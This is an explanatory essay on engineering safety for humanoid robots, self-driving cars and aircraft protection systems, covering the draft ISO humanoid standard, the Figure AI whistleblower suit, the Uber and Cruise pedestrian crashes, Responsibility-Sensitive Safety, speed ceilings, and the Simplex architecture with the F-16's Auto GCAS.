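The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers legged and wheeled robots that balance actively, with any number of arms. By mid-2026 it was a committee draft, which ISO listed as open for consultation within the committee. It still needed a wider vote and final approval. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put completion around mid-2028. DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt the text as a European and German standard.

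ISO limits the standard to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, so it will not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, although a remotely steered humanoid poses the same falling hazard as an autonomous one. A planned second part will cover complete applications.

More than 60 people in a study group at the IEEE, the engineering association, worked for over a year on what such standards would need (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). On stability, the group called for measurable criteria, test methods and safety standards designed for robots that balance actively. These should cover both how a robot behaves when it falls and models that predict the risk of a fall. Without an agreed measure of stability, a buyer cannot compare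 two manufacturers' claims that their robots rarely fall.

Aaron Prather, who led the group, expected finished standards to take another 18 to 36 months, which would put them between March 2027 and September 2028. Oitzman concludes that companies cannot deploy humanoids safely alongside people until then. That may be right about safety, but humanoids are already around people. The Californian company Figure AI tested its household software in 30 homes, where it completed 237 of 420 trials, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, has said the company keeps well over a thousand robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff.

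US regulators are at an earlier stage. On 23 November 2026 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, asked the public which research on humanoids at work should come first. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) says the notice contains eight questions, proposes no new rules and is open for comments until 22 February 2027. NIOSH asks which hazards deserve the most attention, which safety controls and design features should get priority, and which tests would show how safe the robots are under realistic working conditions. It notes that experience with fixed industrial robots may not fully answer these questions.

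### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Little public evidence exists on how hard a humanoid can hit someone. The most specific claims come from a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety. He filed it on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Everything in the next three paragraphs is his allegation unless another source is named.

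Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, which says that in his first week Gruendel found no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for the robots. In July 2025 he ran impact tests in which the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* identifies the robot as the Figure 02, which Figure says worked for 11 months at a BMW plant.

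In a separate incident, a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee who was standing next to the robot. The punch left a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the stainless-steel door. Gruendel told the chief engineer that the company needed to move staff away from the robots immediately.

Gruendel also pressed for an emergency stop. According to Gizmodo, the company cooperated at first and then more or less abandoned the effort. The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) lists an emergency-stop certification among the safety measures that Figure allegedly removed or downgraded. Landymore adds that the chief engineer had another safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked. Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, citing a "change in direction", according to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note on the case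 by the law firm DDG.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" his "falsehoods" in court. As of early December 2026, no trial had tested any of the claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

The court could decide whether the dismissal was retaliation without deciding how dangerous the robot was. DDG explains that the suit rests on California's whistleblower protections, one of which covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. Current robots would also need new measurements of how hard they hit, because Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) announced the retirement of the Figure 02 fleet in favour of its successor.

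If the force measurements are roughly right, the robot was far outside the limits for arms that may touch people. Twenty times the face limit would be 1,300 newtons. An emergency stop would not have brought the robot within those limits, because a fist moving at 3 metres per second covers the last 30 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is too fast for anyone to press a button. The button is still needed to stop a malfunctioning robot before it strikes again, but the force of the first blow depends on the arm's speed, mass and padding.

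### Gentler arms

Designers can reduce the harm in several ways, each of which depends on different things working. The table lists balance control, which uses mostly internal sensing, separately from detecting people.

| Measure | Needs balance control | Needs to detect people |
|---|---|---|
| Light limbs, low-ratio or tendon drives | no | no |
| Padding | no | no |
| Controlled sitting or kneeling | yes | only to avoid landing on someone |
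| Fence around the robot | no | no |
| Stopping when someone approaches | yes | yes |
| Base that stands without power | no | no |

Lighter limbs help, but when a person's face is trapped, the permitted speed rises only with the square root of the reduction in mass. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms may move at 0.12 metres per second, and one with an effective mass of 1 kilogram may move at 0.24.

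Part of the effective mass comes from the motors' spinning rotors. A gearbox with ratio *N* multiplies a rotor's inertia by *N*² at the joint. If a rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kilogram square metres drives a hand half a metre from the joint, it adds 4 kilograms to the hand's effective mass with a ratio of 100, but only 0.04 kilograms with a ratio of 10. At the lower ratio, the motor has to produce ten times the torque to lift the same load, so it will need a bigger rotor, but even a rotor with ten times the inertia adds only 0.4 kilograms.

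A low gear ratio makes the arm gentler at any given speed, but it also lets the arm move faster. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, the motor moves the hand at 1.6 metres per second through the 100:1 gearbox and could move it at 16 metres per second through the 10:1 gearbox. The high ratio caps the speed mechanically, so a designer who gives it up has to rely on a limit in the electronic controller instead.

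*Tendon drives* pull on the joints with cables, so the motors can sit in the torso. Moving a 1-kilogram motor there from the wrist reduces the hand's effective mass by most of a kilogram, while moving it from halfway up the arm reduces it by only a quarter of a kilogram.

Padding works with the power off and needs no sensors. If a 2-kilogram arm hits a trapped face at 0.5 metres per second, it has to lose 0.25 joules. An ideal pad that held the force at 65 newtons would need to compress by about 4 millimetres. Real foam stiffens near the end of its travel, so the layer would have to be thicker. Padding is less practical for falls. In the earlier example of a robot toppling against someone's chest, the pad would have to absorb about 40 joules at no more than 280 newtons, which takes 14 centimetres of compression, and the robot's weight would still press on the person afterwards.

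### Sitting down as a stop

Machinery engineers distinguish between an emergency stop that cuts the power at once and one that first brings the machine to rest under power. The second kind suits a humanoid better because the robot can lower itself into a sitting or kneeling position, with a base wide enough to keep it stable, before the motors switch off.

When the 60-kilogram robot lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.4 metres, it loses 294 joules of potential energy. If it does this over two seconds, the legs absorb about 150 watts on average, a modest load for motors that can carry the robot upstairs. The remaining 235 joules matter only if something knocks the seated robot over.

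This sequence uses only joint angles, a tilt sensor and the forces under the feet, so it still works when a camera misses a person. It also needs clear space, because a child sitting behind the robot would take a large share of its 589-newton weight. The robot can avoid this only by detecting the child or by working where children cannot go. In the formal condition, "sit down" is harmless only if *W* excludes people underneath.

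A more basic weakness is that the robot may need to stop because the parts it uses to sit down have failed. Spring-loaded brakes close on a factory arm when the power fails, so a dead battery or a cut cable stops it safely. On a humanoid, the battery, the leg motors and the balance software must all keep working for another two seconds while it sits down. Suppose each leg has six joints, each joint fails dangerously once in a million hours, and any such failure makes the robot fall. Joint failures alone would then make it fall about once in 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years of continuous running. That rate corresponds to performance level a, far short of the level d expected of a factory arm's protective stop. A fleet of a thousand robots would have such a fall every three or four days. Redundant motors and batteries would make these falls rarer, but they would also make the robot heavier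 and therefore less safe.

Locking the joints, as on a factory arm, is a poor fallback. A robot with both feet flat on the floor might stay up, but one in mid-stride would topple like the stiff pole in the earlier calculation. A better fallback is to let the legs fold slowly. A motor with its windings connected together resists turning even without power, which could slow the descent. But the resistance at the joint grows with the square of the gear ratio, so the low ratios that make an arm gentler also make a leg fold faster. The robot may still tip sideways as it folds, since nothing is balancing it.

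### Keeping people out of falling range

Until a balancing robot can stop reliably, the simplest protection is to keep people out of its reach. A 1.8-metre robot can reach 1.8 metres from its feet when it falls, and further if its arms are stretched out or it is holding a box. A fence beyond that range protects people whatever the robot perceives and however it fails, provided the fence can withstand the fall. But fencing the robot off defeats the main reason for buying a humanoid, which is to have it work in places built for people.

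Sensors can replace the fence if the robot sits down whenever someone approaches. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in the two seconds that the robot needs to sit. Adding the 1.8 metres of falling range gives a separation of 5 metres, before any allowance for reaction time or measurement error. The arm in the earlier separation example needed about 1.2 metres. In an ordinary warehouse aisle, the robot would spend much of its day sitting down. This arrangement is also the most fragile option in the table, because it needs perception and balance control to work at the same time.

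Where the floor is flat, a designer can put the humanoid's upper body on a wheeled base that stays upright without power. The emergency stop can then cut the drive power and apply brakes, as it does on a factory arm. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and the robot brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the base must extend at least 28 centimetres in front of the centre of mass to keep the robot from tipping, and further if the arms are holding something heavy. Such a robot can't climb stairs, but in a warehouse with level floors that seems a minor drawback compared with the benefit of a stop that works even when the robot's other systems have failed.

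## Self-driving cars, which are too heavy for a harmless collision

A car stays upright without power, so unlike a humanoid, it can brake to a stop without risking a fall. But it is far heavier than any of the robots discussed so far, and it is useful only at speeds that injure people. Protecting people therefore depends mainly on detecting them in time.

### The factory limits applied to a car

Suppose a car weighing 1,800 kilograms had to stay within the factory limit for contact with a face. Under the collision formula, its maximum speed would be 0.11 metres per second if the person's head can recoil and 0.006 if the head is trapped against a wall. The car would take about 15 minutes to travel 100 metres at the higher speed and an hour to travel about 20 metres at the lower one.

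The higher figure is close to the Panda arm's 0.15 metres per second, even though the arm's effective mass is more than 300 times smaller than the car's. When the head can recoil, the reduced mass in the formula can't exceed the head's 4.4 kilograms, so extra mass in the object that hits it makes little difference. That limit doesn't apply if the head is trapped, and the permitted speed is then inversely proportional to the square root of the car's mass.

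Cars usually hit the legs or trunk first, but the speed must still be low for the collision to be harmless. With ISO's values for a chest that can recoil, the limit is 0.28 metres per second, or 1 kilometre per hour.

Padding can't make a collision with a car harmless either. At 40 kilometres per hour, a pad would have to compress by 16 metres to keep the force on a 75-kilogram person at 280 newtons. A force cap therefore can't make a useful car safe, and people near it depend on the car detecting them and braking.

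### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

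The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a *lidar*, which measures distance with laser light. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 108 metres away and travelling at 71 kilometres per hour. Gentle braking from that moment, at 1.8 metres per second squared, would have stopped the car in time.

Uber's software combined data from all the sensors into one classification for each object. It then predicted the object's path from its classification and its earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again.

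| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
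| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

No prediction before the last two rows put her in the car's path, so the car kept its speed. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 63 kilometres per hour.

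The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. A simple calculation suggests that if it had braked immediately instead of delaying, at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 28 kilometres per hour. Police found that the tyres and road surface allowed about 9 metres per second squared, which would have stopped the car just short of her. Neither estimate includes the time that brakes take to build up force, so the real impact speeds would have been higher.

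The operator was supposed to catch such failures, but she was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors.

Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was travelling at about the top speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function. Even so, the results suggest that Uber had removed a useful second layer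 of protection.

After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during self-driving, changed its own software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and allowed hard braking to soften a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unfamiliar object, because engineers had already studied this crash in detail.

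### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

The taxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. It accelerated from 9 to 22 kilometres per hour as she crossed its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be clear in time. She then stopped in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. The taxi's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users.

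After the Nissan hit her, the taxi's software could classify her only intermittently. The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before impact, when the software detected that something was in the road ahead, and hit her at 30 kilometres per hour.

Koopman says the taxi could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. But according to the technical report's summary, the collision may have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. She entered the lane 6.6 metres ahead of the taxi, which needed about 4.2 metres to stop if it could brake at 8 metres per second squared. That left less than 0.3 seconds to react, so whether the taxi could have avoided her depends on small differences in delay and braking force.

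The taxi stopped with the woman underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it drove off again, dragging her 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. It was meant to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over out of traffic after a side collision. The taxi's own body had hidden much of the woman from its lidar, and the software wrongly identified a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but a map error kept the software from recognising this.

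The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stopped condition and doesn't guarantee minimal risk. In this case, the fallback for a collision relied on the same faulty picture of the world. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles, according to the US vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA. Cruise said the defect made vehicles pull over in some cases when they should have stayed where they were.

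The taxi's internal sensors finally caused it to stop. The woman's body was resisting the taxi's motion, so the wheels turned at different speeds, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault. It never detected that someone was underneath. If the mismatch hadn't triggered a stop, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

A simpler rule would keep a car still after any impact until a person has checked the scene. It would need only a sensor that detects the impact, and it would work whether the software classified the object as a pedestrian or a traffic cone. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed permission to move from Cruise's remote staff, who were connected to it within five seconds of the impact.

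The rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic, and Cruise's vehicles had already annoyed the city by obstructing roads and emergency crews. Standing still can also do harm. The taxi came to rest with a tyre on the woman's leg, much as a factory arm with locked brakes can keep a hand trapped. But if the taxi had stayed still, it would not have dragged her.

### A following distance with a mathematical proof

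The best-known proposal for making a self-driving car's decisions provably safe is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns common-sense rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind", into formulas that the car's planner must obey.

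For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ that of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to respond and might accelerate at up to *a* in the meantime. It then brakes at *b* or harder. The formula assumes that the front car brakes no harder than *B*.

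Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared.

| Term | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel while it responds | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 |
| Rear car's braking distance | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.13 |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.00 |
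| **Total** | | **40.38** |

The rear car therefore has to stay about 40 metres behind, a gap of two seconds. If the gap gets any smaller, it must start braking within the response time and continue until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, because each period that starts at a safe distance also ends at one, with no collision in between. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that there are no collisions along the direction of travel, using KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems.

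RSS aims to ensure that a car never *causes* an accident, given reasonable assumptions about everyone else. It cannot prevent every accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, its braking distance shrinks to 20 metres and the gap is 5 metres too short. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would cover every case, but the required gap would grow to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose values that balance safety against the flow of traffic.

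The proof also assumes that the speeds and distances in the formula are correct. The formula resembles the one for the protective distance around factory robots but lacks its allowances for measurement error. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe how a car should plan its driving, they initially assume a sensing state that "faithfully represents the world around us".

Suppose the car ahead is stationary, but the sensors report that it is moving at 20 metres per second. The rule permits a gap of 40 metres when the car needs 65 to stop. Even if the software corrects the error at that moment, under the formula's worst-case assumptions the car hits the stationary one at 14 metres per second. If the sensors miss the stationary car, the planner has no distance to check.

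RSS would not have saved Herzberg if it had relied on the scene that Uber's software produced. At 3.9 seconds before impact, that scene showed her as a vehicle driving along the next lane, for which RSS would not have required braking. With the correct scene, RSS would have required the car to brake, because its rules make cars give way even to pedestrians without priority if they enter the road at a safe distance.

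RSS makes some allowance for what a car can't see. If a parked van blocks the view, the planner has to account for the possibility that someone may come out from behind it, within reasonable assumptions about their speed. This works because the software can detect that the van is blocking its view, but it has no similar warning when it mistakes a person for something else.

### Three sensing systems and a vote

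Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately. They aim for no more than one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours of driving, while human driving in the US causes about one fatal accident per million hours. Testing a complete system against their target would take more than a billion hours, so they propose building three sensing subsystems that use different technologies. The car treats a situation as dangerous if at least two of the three classify it that way.

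Let *p* be the chance that any one subsystem misses a danger in an hour of driving. If the misses are independent, the chance that two particular subsystems both miss it is *p*². To allow for some dependence, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues multiply this by a factor *c*. There are three pairs, so the chance that the vote misses a danger is at most 3*cp*². Counting false alarms as well doubles the bound to 6*cp*².

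If *p* is one in 100,000 and *c* is 1, the bound for misses is 0.3 per billion hours, well within the target. Each subsystem then needs only about 100,000 hours of test data.

The weak point is *c*. Suppose that in each pair of subsystems, one in a hundred of either subsystem's misses is shared by the other. Each pair then fails together once in 10 million hours, which makes *c* 1,000. The bound for misses rises to 300 in a billion hours, 300 times the target. The target can be met only if no more than about one miss in 30,000 is shared.

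Testing each subsystem separately can't show that shared misses are this rare. Engineers would have to show that each pair of subsystems fails together less than about once in three billion hours, which again takes billions of hours of data. The proposal therefore replaces most of the testing with an argument for why the subsystems should fail at different times.

The argument is fairly convincing for weather. Radar works in rain and fog, but irrelevant metal objects that rarely affect cameras can interfere with it. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect it to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there.

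The proposal is less convincing for design mistakes, because three teams could all forget people who cross outside a crosswalk, or train their networks on recordings that contain few of them. Uber's car shows how an omission in the software can defeat several good sensors at once. It isn't a direct test of the proposal, because its lidar, radar and cameras fed a single classification instead of voting separately.

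The car could instead brake whenever any one subsystem detects a danger. It would then miss only dangers that all three missed, but false alarms would rise to about three per 100,000 hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would brake hard for no reason about three times a day. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worry about this because a car behind may not stop in time. They also note that an unnecessary emergency stop isn't dangerous at low speed, so a slower car can act on a single alarm.

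### What a speed ceiling can do

A car can enforce a fixed maximum speed using only its internal sensors, and this limits how hard it can hit someone it never detects. Because a car is so heavy, the speed limit can't keep the impact below the pain threshold, so the designer has to accept some risk of injury.

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated the risk to pedestrians from 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit someone aged 16 or older. Because their databases contained too many severe crashes, they weighted the cases to match national figures. The risk of serious injury or death reached 10% at 24 kilometres per hour and 50% at 49. The risk of death alone reached 10% at 50 kilometres per hour and 50% at 68.

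The table's values for other speeds come from curves of the same type drawn through these points. The last column shows the impact speed if the car detects the person 12 metres ahead, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed ceiling (km/h) | Serious injury or death, person never noticed | Death, person never noticed | Impact speed, person noticed at 12 m (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
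| 20 | 7% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 30 | 16% | 0.9% | 0 |
| 40 | 31% | 3% | 5 |
| 50 | 52% | 10% | 33 |
| 60 | 72% | 27% | 48 |
| 70 | 86% | 56% | 61 |

A lower maximum speed reduces the harm from hitting something the car failed to detect, and it gives late detection a much better chance of preventing a collision. At 40 kilometres per hour the car almost stops before reaching the person, while at 70 it has barely slowed down.

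Researchers often define a safe impact speed as one with a 10% risk of serious injury. A ceiling of 24 kilometres per hour is about 60 times the factory limit for a head that can recoil, but well below the speed limit of 25 miles per hour (40 kilometres per hour) common in American residential areas. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* suggests that a limit of 25 miles per hour may be too high for city centres and other places with many people on foot.

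The exact figures are uncertain. An earlier US estimate, based on crashes in the 1990s, put the 10% risk of death at 39 kilometres per hour rather than 50. Monfort and Mueller left out children, so their curves are a poor basis for capping a car's speed outside a school.

The shape of the car also matters, and the protection it offers doesn't depend on sensing. Monfort and Mueller put the risk of serious injury or death at 56 kilometres per hour at 52% for a vehicle with the front height of a typical car and 91% for one with the front height of a typical pickup. At 24 kilometres per hour, the risks were 9% and 11%. A company that wants its driverless cars to travel faster therefore has a good reason to give them low fronts.

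A speed limit does little to protect someone who is already under the car. The Cruise taxi dragged the woman at no more than 12 kilometres per hour, half the speed that researchers treat as safe for an impact. Factory robots likewise need a far lower speed limit where they could clamp a person than where they could only bump into one.

### Restricting where the car may drive

If a car has to travel faster, the operator can try to keep people out of its way. *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Tefft, 2011) recommends low speeds where cars and pedestrians may meet, and physical separation where traffic needs to be fast. It also lists vehicles that detect pedestrians as an option. A fenced lane for driverless shuttles protects people even if the shuttles' sensors fail, as long as people stay outside the fence.

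Most restrictions on self-driving cars are weaker because they exist only in software or in the operator's instructions. A company defines an *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds and conditions for which it designed the system. Uber excluded highways, heavy rain and speeds above 45 miles per hour (72 kilometres per hour). Its software would start only on routes that the company had already mapped, but the operator was responsible for enforcing limits on conditions such as the weather.

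These restrictions did not protect Herzberg. The car was on a mapped route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times, and it stayed below its speed ceiling. If a car fails to detect an adult and hits them at that ceiling, they are more likely to die than survive. The route included ordinary streets that anyone could walk across.

A software boundary also works only if the car locates itself correctly. Uber's car checked its position mainly by comparing lidar readings with the stored map, so the boundary depended on perception. A speed ceiling that changes from street to street has the same weakness, because a car that gets its location wrong may apply the ceiling for a faster road. A single low ceiling on every road avoids this problem, but makes the car slow even where nobody is walking. That may be acceptable for a shuttle on a campus or in a city centre, but a taxi that has to cross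 a whole city would be much less useful.

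## Two aircraft systems that take the controls

A self-driving car can brake to a stop when the situation is unclear, but an aircraft has to keep flying. A system that protects an aircraft may therefore have to fly it for a few seconds, so it can cause a crash as well as prevent one. A system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighter pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. An automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down because of a single false sensor reading, and two of the aircraft crashed. Neither system involves learning, but the Air Force has let neural networks fly a modified F-16.

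### A simple controller behind a complex one

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed the *Simplex architecture*, a way to use a controller that nobody can fully verify. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. A decision module monitors the aircraft's state and switches between this controller and a simpler safety controller that engineers can verify. Simplex hands over control completely, unlike a safety filter built on a control barrier function, which adjusts individual commands.

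A program can sort a list with a fast, unverified routine, check that the result is in order, and use a slow, verified routine if it isn't. An aircraft's decision module has to switch while recovery is still possible, because if it waits to check the result of a command, the aircraft may already be too low to recover.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this condition with two sets of states. *Admissible* states satisfy every safety constraint, such as staying above the ground. *Recoverable* states are those admissible states from which the safety controller can keep the aircraft in admissible states from then on. An aircraft 50 metres above the ground and descending at 150 metres per second is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one.

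Suppose an aircraft at height *h* is descending at speed *s*, and the safety controller can accelerate it upwards at *a*. The aircraft loses *s*²/(2*a*) of height before it stops descending, so the state is recoverable if *h* is greater than *s*²/(2*a*). At 150 metres per second, with an upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs 281 metres of height.

The decision module has to switch slightly earlier than that, because the complex controller stays in charge until the next check. A common method is to shrink the recoverable set by the most that the state can change between checks. If the checks are *T* seconds apart and the complex controller can accelerate the aircraft downwards at up to *d*, the module switches when

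*h* < *sT* + ½*dT*² + (*s* + *dT*)² / 2*a*.

With a check every 0.1 seconds and *d* equal to 20 metres per second squared, the threshold is 304 metres. The formula has the same structure as the RSS following distance for cars.

When the state has many variables, engineers often describe the recoverable set as an ellipsoid, *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1, as in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017). Here *x* is the list of variables, and the matrix *P* comes from the design of the safety controller. For example, the condition might be (*p*/10)² + (*r*/5)² < 1, where *p* is the error in the aircraft's pitch in degrees and *r* is how fast the error is growing in degrees per second. An error of 6 degrees growing at 3 degrees per second gives 0.72, so the aircraft can recover. An error of 8 degrees growing at 4 degrees per second gives 1.28, so the aircraft may not recover, even though each value is acceptable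 on its own.

The decision module can return control once the aircraft is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. How often it intervenes depends on how accurately engineers know the recoverable set. If they underestimate the set, the safety controller takes over when it doesn't need to and the system performs worse. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty in designing the switch. Overestimating the set is worse, because the switch may come too late to recover.

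*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module both run correctly. Both also need correct values for the aircraft's height and speed. Neither needs the complex controller's world model, so Simplex can protect against a controller that is badly wrong about its surroundings, but not against a false altitude reading that the decision module also uses.

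ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is an aviation standard for such arrangements. It calls the approach *run-time assurance* and offers it as an alternative to proving at the design stage that a complex function is safe. It also covers commercial products not developed to traditional aerospace standards. An earlier version applied only to unmanned aircraft, according to its title as cited in a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the revision, but the 2021 title refers to aircraft systems in general.

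### The F-16's last-moment pull-up

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occur when the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two such crashes from late 2014 in which the pilots became disoriented, one while intercepting another aircraft over the Gulf of Mexico and the other on approach to a base in the Middle East. A pilot can also pass out during a hard turn, when the acceleration drains blood from the brain.

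The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes over in such cases. It has one recovery manoeuvre, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as a predefined roll and pull, and it repeats the same steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started the recovery now, first rolling upright and then pulling up.
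2. It looks up the height of the ground along and around that path in a stored terrain map.
3. If the path clears the ground by a set margin, it does nothing.
4. If the path is about to lose that margin, it takes the controls, flies the manoeuvre and then gives them back.

The roll matters because an F-16 that pulls up while upside down flies into the ground sooner. In the earlier example, an upright aircraft needed 281 metres to stop descending. If it first has to spend 1.5 seconds rolling upright, it loses another 225 metres and needs 506 in total. A fixed minimum height would be too low for some dives and would interrupt ordinary low flying.

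The designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Collision avoidance comes last because the system runs on every mission, while a pilot very rarely needs saving. If the system pulled up hard at the wrong moment, it could kill a pilot who was in no danger, for example by flying into another aircraft just above. If it pulled up too early, fighter pilots who train close to the ground would have a reason to switch it off, as factory workers do with safeguards that slow production. Under this ranking, the system should not take the controls when its data is unreliable, which leaves the pilot no worse off than in an F-16 without it.

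The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Popular Science reports two later cases over Nevada, about six months apart, in which the pilot had lost consciousness. In one of them the system engaged at about 2,600 feet (790 metres). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count of saves, 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, but a count of saves doesn't include the times the system failed to act. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but the laboratory helped to develop it. In April 2026, Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* said that the system's capability was still being expanded.

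### What the pull-up still has to know

Auto GCAS doesn't depend on the pilot being awake or knowing which way is up, and it would work the same way if a neural network were flying. But it does need data on the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and on the height of the ground. The manoeuvre is safe only if that data is roughly right, so Auto GCAS isn't a perception-independent limit by the definition used for robot arms.

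An error in the map or the aircraft's position can be fatal. If the map shows the ground 50 metres lower than it is, and the margin is zero, the aircraft starts to pull up 50 metres too low. With the same upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, it hits the ground descending at 63 metres per second. An error in horizontal position has a similar effect over mountains, because being 100 metres out on a slope of one in two makes the expected ground height wrong by 50 metres.

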